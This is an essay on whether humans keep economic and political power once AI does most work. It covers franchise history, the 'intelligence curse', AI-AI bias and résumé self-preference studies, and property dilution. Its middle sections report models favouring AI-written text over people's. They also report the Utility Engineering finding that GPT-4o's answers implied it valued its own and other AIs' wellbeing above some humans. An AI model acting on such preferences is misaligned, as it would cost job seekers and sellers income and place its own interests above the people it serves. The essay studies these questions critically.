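Poor men in most Western countries could not vote in 1800, but most could by 1920. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave up their monopoly on power to avoid revolution. They argue that handing out money instead would not have worked, because nobody would have trusted the elites to keep paying.

Suppose that by revolting, each poor household could win $500 a year. The rich could offer $500 right away, but once the threat of revolt had passed, nothing would make them pay again the next year, so the poor would have little reason to accept. If the rich gave those households the vote, the households could set the taxes themselves. On this theory, the vote was a promise that the rich could not easily break. A basic income granted to people with no political power would be like the $500 offer, because the government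 could stop paying whenever it wanted.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about fear more than need, and it has several rivals. Modernisation theory, which *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts with theirs, holds that economic growth leads to democracy. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate, because politicians who had to please many voters would spend on things like clean water instead of favours for a few. Party rivalry also played a part in 1867, when Britain's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Fear of revolution explains women's suffrage least well, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no uprising seemed likely.

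The vote also did not always bring the redistribution that the poor had supposedly been promised. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy is associated with more secondary schooling but not with a uniform fall in inequality.

#### Soldiers, workers and schools

The military version of the argument is that states that need mass armies have to give their people something in return. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than other countries did. They think people came to see it as unfair that the poor supplied the soldiers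 while the rich kept their profits.

Being needed seems to have helped people only where they could refuse to cooperate and survive the refusal, as striking workers often could. Prussia conscripted men for about a century without giving them an equal vote. From 1849 to 1918 it divided voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and the few rich men in the top class chose as many electors as the many poor men in the bottom one. Slaveholders in the American South needed their slaves' labour even more, and used violence to get it.

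Schooling has a similar history. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that states invested more in primary education when they faced military rivals, which fits the view that governments wanted capable soldiers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that a majority of countries had most of their children in primary school before they became democracies. In her account, rulers who had lived through internal revolts hoped schools would teach obedience. On either account, the state built schools for its own purposes. A government with robot soldiers and automated police would have less use for capable soldiers and obedient citizens. But parents would still want schools, and in a democracy they can vote to keep them.

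Pensioners are the best reason to doubt that governments serve only those who work or fight. They do neither, yet in most democracies few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because so many pensioners vote. Younger workers who expect to retire also help protect pensions, but politicians who need votes to stay in office depend on citizens even if the economy doesn't. The dependence argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how citizens' votes would lose their influence over politicians.

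### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine apply the oil comparison to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that institutions will lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work more cheaply. They call the result the "intelligence curse", and they expect most people to depend on charity from the powerful unless someone changes the incentives.

A rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies could be a sign that governments are starting to depend less on their citizens. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue. If taxes on AI companies supplied a share closer to that of oil in Norway or Saudi Arabia, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens could earn an income.

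The comparison is stronger in some respects than in others.

| | Oil | AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The state or a few companies | A few AI developers, chipmakers and power suppliers | Fairly well |
| Need for people | Few in the oilfields, but many as soldiers, officials and teachers | Perhaps few anywhere | AI could be worse |
| State's income | Often from wells it owns | From taxes on private companies | Only in part |
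| Buyers | Mostly foreigners with incomes of their own | Firms and households at home and abroad | Poorly, if the households lose their wages |
| Lifespan | Wells run dry | No fixed stock to exhaust, though rivals can make a model obsolete | AI income could last longer, but is less secure for any one owner |

The most important difference between oil and AI may be how the state gets its money. Oil cannot move abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes it as the easiest industry to tax and well suited to state ownership. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, when private companies kept most of the profit and, according to Andersen and Ross, oil did little harm to democracy. A government that depended on AI taxes would have to keep AI companies willing to invest and trade. That would limit what the government could do, but it would give bargaining power to the companies rather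 than the bookkeeper.

Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds may be the only way to support families without wages, but the more a government collects from AI, the more closely it resembles a rentier state. Norway's record suggests that this is safest where voters firmly control the government before the money arrives. Ross's figures don't apply directly to this case, because his measure of ordinary taxes includes taxes on company profits, which an AI-funded state would rely on.

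Most countries have no leading AI company. If their people lost work to foreign AI, their governments would lose wage taxes without gaining revenue comparable to oil income, so they would have to tax the use of AI or find some other source. Countries that do have leading AI companies would still need customers. An oil exporter can sell to customers who earn their money abroad, but if wages fell everywhere, AI companies would lose household customers everywhere. Drago and Laine reply that firms, landlords and energy suppliers could trade among themselves, with production serving the goals of the states and wealthy people who controlled it. That is possible in principle, but the shift would ruin many businesses that sell to the public, and their owners would have strong reasons to fight it.

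Drago and Laine think the outcome can be avoided, but that avoiding it probably requires democracy. They doubt that the threat of revolt, which helped the people of Oman, would be enough, because a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could find and defeat most rebels. Oil has never made a ruler that independent of his people. Iran's shah had enormous oil revenues and a large, well-equipped army, but in late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and in February 1979 his government fell on the same day that the army's commanders declared themselves neutral.

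## Do AI systems favour other AI systems over people?

Iran's oil workers had leverage because the shah needed their work. People who sell goods or labour to AI agents could lose income without any dispute if those agents tended to choose someone else. Luna, an AI agent, already picks the stock at Andon Market. If many buyers and employers were agents like Luna, even a modest preference for machine-made offers would leave people with fewer sales and jobs, without anyone intending it or changing the law.

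### Choosing between a person's pitch and a machine's

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out identical applications under different names, such as a Swedish-sounding one and an Arab-sounding one. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted the method to machines. They kept the item the same and changed who had described it. (One of the six authors, Jan Kulveit, was also the lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment.)

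The study used 109 products from an online marketplace, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human-written advertisement, abstract or Wikipedia plot summary. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own versions. The same models then chose which product or film to recommend, or which paper to include in a literature review, without being told who had written each description. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, includes the prompt for products, which said that the model's client wanted a decision even if the two products seemed to do the same job.

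People also judged the descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so those allow a comparison.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | How often models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

A model might choose the AI's version because it is better written. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only how much more often models choose it than people do, reasoning that better writing should sway people too. By that standard, the bias is very large for products and moderate for papers, and it disappears for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summary. The product test is also the best controlled. GPT-4 first reduced each advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote from that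 list, so both versions described the same facts. For films, the models had only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory.

The study's weak point is its comparison with people, which relied on 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Models may also detect signs of quality that people miss, though it is hard to see what those would be in an advertisement rewritten from a list of features.

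The order of the options also matters. GPT-4, for example, picked whichever film came first 73 per cent of the time. Each pair therefore appeared in both orders, which stops the order from helping either writer but hides part of the preference. Suppose a model automatically picks the first option in 80 per cent of cases and chooses the machine's text in 90 per cent of the rest. It will choose the machine's text only 58 per cent of the time overall, so the averages in the table may understate the bias.

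### A shared taste for machine prose

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. After adjusting for each writer's popularity across the models and each model's general preference for machine text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The margin of error was −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference. The models shared a much stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Żatuchin declares an interest, as he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

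Models may share this preference because AI-written text is familiar to them. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Laurito and colleagues raise the less innocent possibility that models mark down signs of a writer's class, race or nationality, which human writing sometimes carries and machine prose lacks. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

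All five models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those that now run businesses. Later research on whether models favour their own work is mixed. In one 2026 test that Żatuchin cites, 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight tended to favour their own answers, and nine tended to favour the other answer.

### Résumés

The preference would hurt people most directly in hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in common use. They had each model they tested rewrite only the opening summary, then asked it to pick the stronger of the original and new versions.

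Xu and colleagues measured how much more likely a model was to pick its own summary than the applicant's, after allowing for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. For the five larger models, the gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 means that it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100. The researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs, and models still chose their own summaries even where these people thought the applicant's was better. When a model only polished the applicant's own words, the preference was generally smaller but remained.

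Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Five candidates each entered a human-written and a machine-written résumé, and the ten résumés competed for four interviews. The machine-written ones were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If these percentages are relative, the 60 per cent figure means a machine-written résumé had about a 49 per cent chance and a human-written one about 31 per cent. A neutral judge would give each a 40 per cent chance. The disadvantage for human-written résumés was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

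The term "self-preference" is slightly misleading. In the tests against people, each model compared the applicant's summary only with its own, so a general preference for machine-written text would produce the same result. When models judged one another's summaries, they favoured their own much less consistently, and GPT-4o tended to prefer DeepSeek-V3's. The judges in the main test also saw only the summaries. A system that also considered the applicants' experience would have other grounds for choosing.

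Xu and colleagues tried two simple fixes. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they had the large model vote alongside two very small models that had shown little or no bias.

| Model | Bias at first | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

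The vote looks like the better fix, but it may work partly by adding noise. If the two small models had voted at random, they would have cut GPT-4o's bias to about 41 points by overruling it a quarter of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The instruction does not have that drawback, but it left most of the bias in place for two of the three models.

### How models rank human and AI wellbeing

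A model's taste in prose reveals little about whether it would put an AI's interests before a person's. To investigate this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". In one example, the choice is between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness.

They then looked for the scores that best reproduced the answers. Each outcome gets an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, because a model does not always answer the same way. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)), where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent if the averages are equal, and about 84 per cent if the average for *x* is higher by one unit of the combined spread.

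Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates by varying the quantity of each good and fitting a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the value of *N* units. To use invented numbers, if *N* extra years of healthy life are worth ln *N* + 2 when a person gets them and ln *N* + 1 when an AI does, then ten years for the AI have the same value as 3.7 years for the person.

GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of certain people. For those last two results, Mazeika and colleagues give only the ranking in their text. The unit was the quality-adjusted life year, a measure from health economics, and nobody knows what such a year would be for a language model.

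The scores partly predict how models answer open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. However, the study did not test what a model would do if its choice had consequences.

### How far the answers depend on the wording

The prompt does not state that choosing one outcome rules out the other, so a model asked which state of the world it prefers could simply pick the more welcome news. One critic reran the test on religions with the study's own code, but stated who would die under each option. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about six Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the same critic found that healthy years counted for much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "an AI assistant based on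 the GPT-4 architecture". The apparent selfishness may therefore come more from the word "you" than from any regard for AIs.

Forcing a choice can also create a ranking where there would otherwise be little or none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that scores for lives in different countries were more even when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and that a hierarchy reappeared without one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models asked to state a preference between two options could answer that they were equal or that it depended, and did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vote that set each model's own interest against its group's. Across 82 models, one description of the vote drew a particular answer 4.3 per cent of the time, while a logically equivalent description drew that answer 68.8 per cent of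 the time.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of this. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little. *EconEvals* (2025) found that 36 versions of a prompt, with different people's names, barely changed how patient six models appeared. These checks mostly made superficial changes to the question. Results shifted more when the question emphasised something different or allowed different answers, and a real decision would differ from the test in both ways.

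Newer models do not clearly have more settled values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model that values an outcome should choose a better version of it at least as often as a worse one. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 did so across all seven versions in 80 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 in 59 per cent. The test is strict, because even a small drop between one version and the next counts as a failure, and most answers moved broadly in the right direction. Even so, these inconsistencies make exchange rates calculated from a model's choices less reliable.

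Later tests using the same kind of forced choice have mostly compared humans with other humans. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, among others, but it ranks people, companies and countries and does not compare humans with AIs. The claim that models value AIs above people is therefore based largely on GPT-4o's answers to one style of question, which are weak evidence of what today's agents would do.

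### What developers tell their models

Developers partly address this in the documents that set out how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to apply the same core values and judgement to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences between humans and AIs. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help other AIs, including copies of itself, behave unsafely. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out self-preservation and gathering resources as goals in their own right.

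*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) drew 16 values from earlier versions of these two documents and tested which ones models prioritised in a set of dilemmas. Models gave more priority to privacy when the outcome affected humans, and to communication when it affected other AIs. The models evidently respond to who is affected, but that is different from ranking humans above AIs or AIs above humans.

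Rules of this kind would apply to an agent that knowingly sided with another AI. They would do much less about a preference for AI-written prose, because an agent could apply the same standards to both sides and still find the AI's pitch more convincing. GPT-4o kept about three-quarters of its bias in the résumé test when Xu and colleagues told it to ignore who wrote the text.

### Who would lose

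An AI system can prefer machine-written text without being hostile to people. In the product test, a human seller whose advertisement came from GPT-4 would have had the same advantage as an AI seller. For now, the preference favours people who use AI over people who don't, and the bookkeeper could gain that advantage in a minute by having a model rewrite her résumé. Laurito and colleagues call the price of doing so a "gate tax". Once nearly everyone uses a model, nobody gains much from it, but anyone who cannot afford a good one, or would rather write for herself, may never get an interview.

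The line would be much harder to cross if only AI agents, or the companies that owned them, had access to the best models. Laurito and colleagues think such agents might gradually come to deal mainly with one another, though they call this speculative. Such a shift would weaken Hanson's argument for human safety, because AIs that traded mainly with one another would have less to lose if human claims failed.

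Competition might correct the bias if some firms avoided it, because an agent that is swayed by prose will sometimes buy the worse product. The economist Gary Becker argued that prejudiced employers lose out in the same way to rivals who hire on merit. Żatuchin's results suggest that models from different companies share the bias, so a firm that wanted to avoid it would have to keep people in charge of its choices or pay a developer to train it out of the model.

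The bookkeeper would have little legal protection in the meantime. Title VII does not stop an employer from rejecting her just because she wrote her own résumé. She might have a case if the software also rejected applicants of her race, sex or national origin at a higher rate than others.

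## Would human property last, and what would it buy?

If nobody would hire the bookkeeper, her family would have to live on its assets, a mortgaged house and $40,000 in a retirement fund. A government could seize those assets. Even if the family kept them, its share of the economy could shrink because other people's or machines' wealth grew faster, which economists call dilution. Housing, food and energy could also become too expensive for the family.

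### Legal protection against seizure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets governments take private property only for "public use" and only if they pay "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, which a state may take only in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. Companies are legal persons, so the protocol also protects them, including any that AIs manage.

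Both guarantees protect an owner's money better than her home. The leading American example is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, had approved a development plan that was expected to create more than 1,000 jobs and raise tax revenue, and it wanted to take the homes of Susette Kelo and several neighbours who refused to sell. The Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. It held that promoting economic development is a long-accepted function of government, and it deferred to the city's judgement that the area was distressed enough to need it. Justice Kennedy, who voted with the majority, added that a city may not use a public benefit as a pretext for favouring a particular company. Justice O'Connor warned in dissent that "nearly all real property is susceptible to condemnation" on the majority's reasoning.

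Suppose a city wanted the bookkeeper's street for a data centre. It could not promise many jobs, but it could promise tax revenue, and the less tax the residents paid, the better the data centre would look by comparison. She would get the market price, after the bank had taken what she owed on the mortgage. Politics has restrained cities more than the Constitution has. *Kelo* made voters so angry that more than 40 states tightened their laws on such takings. (The New London site then stood empty for years.)

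European owners cannot always count on the full market price when the law forces them to sell. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's family challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses from the landlord, often for much less than they were worth. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law, reasoning that a social reform can justify paying an owner less than full value.

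Neither guarantee offers much protection against taxes. Protocol 1 expressly allows states to collect them, and American courts almost never treat a general tax as a taking. A government that wanted human wealth could therefore tax it more easily than seize it. A LessWrong discussion, *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, raises a related worry. Revolutionaries took the nobles' wealth by force, but one group of nobles might instead have made the law so complex that the others lost their wealth through due process. AIs could write such laws far more easily than people could follow them.

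Kulveit points out that property depends on a state willing to enforce it. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he says a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. These guarantees also depend on a state willing to enforce them.

### How fast dilution could work

Suppose AIs hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth, humans hold the other 99 per cent, and the AIs' wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster. With continuous growth, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth rises by a factor of *e*^(0.05*t*) after *t* years. AI wealth equals human wealth when that factor reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 years. If the growth gap is 20 points, it takes about 23 years.

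| Years | Human share, 5-point gap | Human share, 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% |
| 25 | 97% | 40% |
| 50 | 89% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 40% | Almost nothing |

The decline starts slowly, so people could easily miss it. With a 20-point gap, humans still own 93 per cent after ten years.

This could happen even if AIs were no better at investing than people. If everyone earned 10 per cent a year, but people spent half of their return on living while AIs reinvested all of theirs, the gap between their growth rates would be 5 percentage points. People would still get richer in that example, with 99 times their original wealth by the time their share of the total had fallen to half. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people would still be outbid for anything that machines could not make more of.

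### The debate over who would own the capital

Much of the recent debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) calculates that with AGI, the share of national income going to workers would eventually approach zero. People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on who owned the machines.

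Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that existing owners of capital would gain power. Talent is currently hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX started and gave it more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies. People without capital would then lose their main way of overtaking those who have it. In Laine's best case, the world would resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway in which nobody's position ever changed.

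Laine was less worried about poverty. He estimated that after 16 doublings of American billionaires' wealth, 1 per cent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If wealth doubled every six months, that would take eight years. At 3 per cent annual growth it would take about 375 years, so how reassuring the estimate is depends almost entirely on how fast wealth grows.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate in ever fewer hands. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more equipment, their returns fell and wages rose. With robots that need no workers, this would no longer happen. The rich save more and get better returns than other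 people, so their share of wealth would keep growing. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this.

The richest 1 per cent of American households already own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. The Gini scale measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The United States is now at 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise this to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa.

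In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander describes a version of the argument that assumes equal returns. Everyone has an equally good AI adviser, so all fortunes grow at the same pace and the distribution stays roughly fixed. Trammell and Patel doubt that small savers would do so well, because the fastest-growing firms are often closed to them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Duvenaud made the same point to 80,000 Hours, citing Anthropic, which was then privately held. If such a firm later sells shares to the public, the bookkeeper's fund can buy them, but it will have missed the earlier growth, which went to private investors.

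#### Millidge's argument that human owners would lose out

All of this assumes that the owners are human, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans would not remain the owners. When an economy changes quickly, most of the growth comes from new kinds of capital, which existing owners have to find and invest in. They could avoid having to pick the right investments by buying a little of everything, but nobody can do that even now, since no index fund holds every startup.

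Human owners would also have trouble charging AIs the full value of the assets they rented out. If people rent out chips at $100 an hour and an AI makes $150 with them, the AI keeps $50. To capture that $50, the owners would have to know what each AI could earn, which is hardest to judge in a new industry. The AI could invest the money and eventually stop renting. In Millidge's simple model, if newcomers took 1 per cent of the total in each round of growth, the original owners' share would fall to half after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have usually kept less than half of the value in a round, though he gives no data.

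The model leaves out the important fact that the newcomers in past economic revolutions were people. An industrialist could reduce a duke's share of English wealth, but humans still owned all of it. AIs can reduce humanity's share only if the law lets them keep what they earn, or if they run trusts and foundations that benefit no human. Consistent with this, Millidge's remedy is to prevent AIs from forming populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way, which goes further than denying them title to property.

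If AIs could own property, Trammell and Patel's reasoning would support Millidge's conclusion. They argue that the future will belong to whoever saves the most and takes well-judged risks, and an AI with no living costs should beat any heir at both. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel discussed what would happen if some humans or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. In practice, the two essays therefore disagree mainly about what the law will allow. The bookkeeper's family would have very little whether or not AIs can own capital. Most capital may end up with a few rich families if only humans can own it, but those families may lose their share too if AIs can own it.

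Guive Assadi, in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), thinks AIs should own property anyway. He defends property rights as a stable way for different parties to coordinate, which resembles Hanson's argument from shared law. Others see nothing wrong with gradual dilution. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison between humans and aristocrats to describe a peaceful future in which people share power with AIs. A commenter on Millidge's essay added that aristocrats were never a single class with a common interest, which is also true of humans. For example, an investor who expects to gain from AI has little reason to defend the bookkeeper's share.

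The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims about wages and the capital tax. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks such replies miss the larger problem, because they use models in which labour still matters to describe a world where it doesn't. He is much less troubled by inequality than Trammell and Patel are. He would not mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and nobody aged or died. He thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich if humans still controlled a state able to collect it.

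### When living costs outgrow income

An owner can also lose her home while the law respects her title to it. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and has a home worth $500,000, on which she pays a property tax of 1 per cent. The tax is $5,000, a tenth of her income. If the home's value grows 10 per cent a year and her income 3 per cent, the tax takes her whole income after about 33 years. (This is ln 10 / 0.07, with continuous growth. Compounding once a year gives 35.)

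By then she would earn about $134,000 and her home would be worth about $13.4 million. She couldn't stay there, but she could sell it and live well somewhere cheaper, if such a place existed. Duvenaud noted that people already praise property taxes for moving older owners out of large houses that young families could use. He thinks the same pressure could one day push humans off their land to make room for more productive beings.

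Voters can limit how fast property tax bills rise. In a 1978 referendum, Californians passed a rule that generally limits increases in a home's taxable value to 2 per cent a year until the owner sells. Under that rule, the homeowner's tax bill after 33 years would be about $9,600, or 7 per cent of her income. The rule gave tenants no such protection, and the prices of food and electricity are harder to control.

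Kulveit and colleagues expect that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more of everything else. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

The strongest reason for optimism is how large such an economy could become. If it grew a thousandfold, all of today's output would be 0.1 per cent of the total. Growth on that scale would take about 234 years at 3 per cent a year, or 26 years at 30 per cent. People could then live as they do now on a share so small that it might be a negligible loss to the machines or their owners.

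This is convincing for medicine, clothes and anything else that machines can make more of, but much less so for land. If people had 0.1 per cent of all income and spent the same fraction of it on land as AIs did, they could afford 0.1 per cent of the Earth's land surface, or about 18 square metres each, including farmland.

People who already owned land would be much better off. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income. They see few signs that this share is rising, though they expect it to approach 100 per cent if machines ever fill the world with solar panels and factories. Even 5 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger would be 50 times everything the world produces today. Humans could live on the rent if they still owned the land and energy sources, but they would be paying rent to the new owners if they had sold early to cover their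 bills.

Ordinary homeowners would get less of this than they might expect. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers pay mostly for the building or for being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy. The bookkeeper's house might therefore never become expensive enough for the tax to drive her out, but it would be a poor substitute for owning what machines need.

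How soon land and energy run short depends on where machines can go. Millidge thinks it would take centuries to build enough in space to capture most of the sun's energy. He doesn't know whether AIs would find it easier to expand into space or to price people out of energy on Earth.

### Owners who were no longer needed

Several of Trammell and Patel's critics doubt that property would survive. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks why anyone treats human property rights as "inviolable laws of physics", and Oliver Habryka, who says ownership has certainly not been that robust in the past. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still obeying the property law of 2025.

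Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause enough destruction. They suggest that the power to destroy could remain widely shared. Kulveit answers that the obvious weapon, an engineered virus, threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to leave fewer people free. History offers better evidence than either argument, because many owners have kept or lost their wealth after others stopped needing them.

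#### The English aristocracy

Millidge, like Duvenaud, uses the decline of the English aristocracy as a warning. Nobody cancelled the aristocrats' titles to their land, and for decades many did well because a growing population needed food. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed farm rents down. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on estates at death, with a top rate of 8 per cent that rose to 40 per cent by 1919. By then most men had the vote and the House of Lords could no longer block a budget.

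Landowners with wheat fields often had to sell, while those with coal or city land could become richer than ever. The Duke of Westminster's family, which lost the *James* case, owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London and is still among the richest in Britain. A family's fortune depended on whether its land was valuable in the new economy and, later, on how heavily voters chose to tax it. This supports Millidge on dilution. It also gives some support to the shared-law view, since industrialists relied on the same property law as the dukes and had little to gain from abolishing it. Millidge concedes that a moderately rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

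#### Constitutional monarchs

British monarchs kept an income by giving up control of its source. In 1760 George III handed the revenue from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment. Today the profits go to the Treasury, and the government pays the royal household a grant linked to them. In 2024–25 the grant was £86 million, a little over £1 per UK resident. The arrangement has lasted because the monarchy costs little, is fairly popular and doesn't threaten the elected government.

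The Greek royal family did worse. Greeks voted to abolish the monarchy in 1974, and in 1994 the state took the family's estates without paying for them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2000 that this violated Protocol 1. It later awarded the former king and two relatives about €13 million, far less than they had asked for. Legal protection was worth something to them even after they had lost all political power, but only because Greece accepted the authority of an outside court. Humans who depended on an AI-run economy might have no such court, and they would cost far more to support than one family.

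#### Colonised peoples

Native Americans lost most of their land under a legal system that strongly protected settlers' property. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), it held that the government owed the Tee-Hit-Ton no compensation for taking timber from land in Alaska. Congress had never recognised them as the land's owners, so the Court did not count their claim as property under the Fifth Amendment.

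Much of the loss happened through ordinary transactions. From 1887 Congress divided many reservations into individual plots and opened the land left over to settlers. Many Native owners then lost their plots through unpaid taxes, debt, fraud or sales under pressure. Native holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, so for most of that time many had no vote on the laws that governed their land.

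The case of Native nations best fits the dependence argument. Settlers wanted the land itself, and they wrote the rules and ran the courts. European powers had once needed Native nations as trading partners and as allies against one another, which gave those nations some protection. That protection weakened sharply after 1815, when Britain stopped backing them against the United States.

Humans would enter an AI economy from a much stronger position, because they write the property laws and AIs own nothing. The comparison would be closer if AIs gained property, drafted the laws on it and decided disputes over it.

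## What income and welfare rights would be worth without wages

The bookkeeper's family owns too little to live on, so without wages it would depend mainly on payments from the state. The law protects those payments much less firmly than ownership of real estate. In the United States, Congress can reduce or abolish nearly all of them by passing an ordinary law, and some would shrink if Congress did nothing.

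### What American law guarantees

Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for nearly twenty years before he retired in 1955. The next year the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Under a law Congress had passed in 1954, it also stopped his pension, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts at $55.60 a month.

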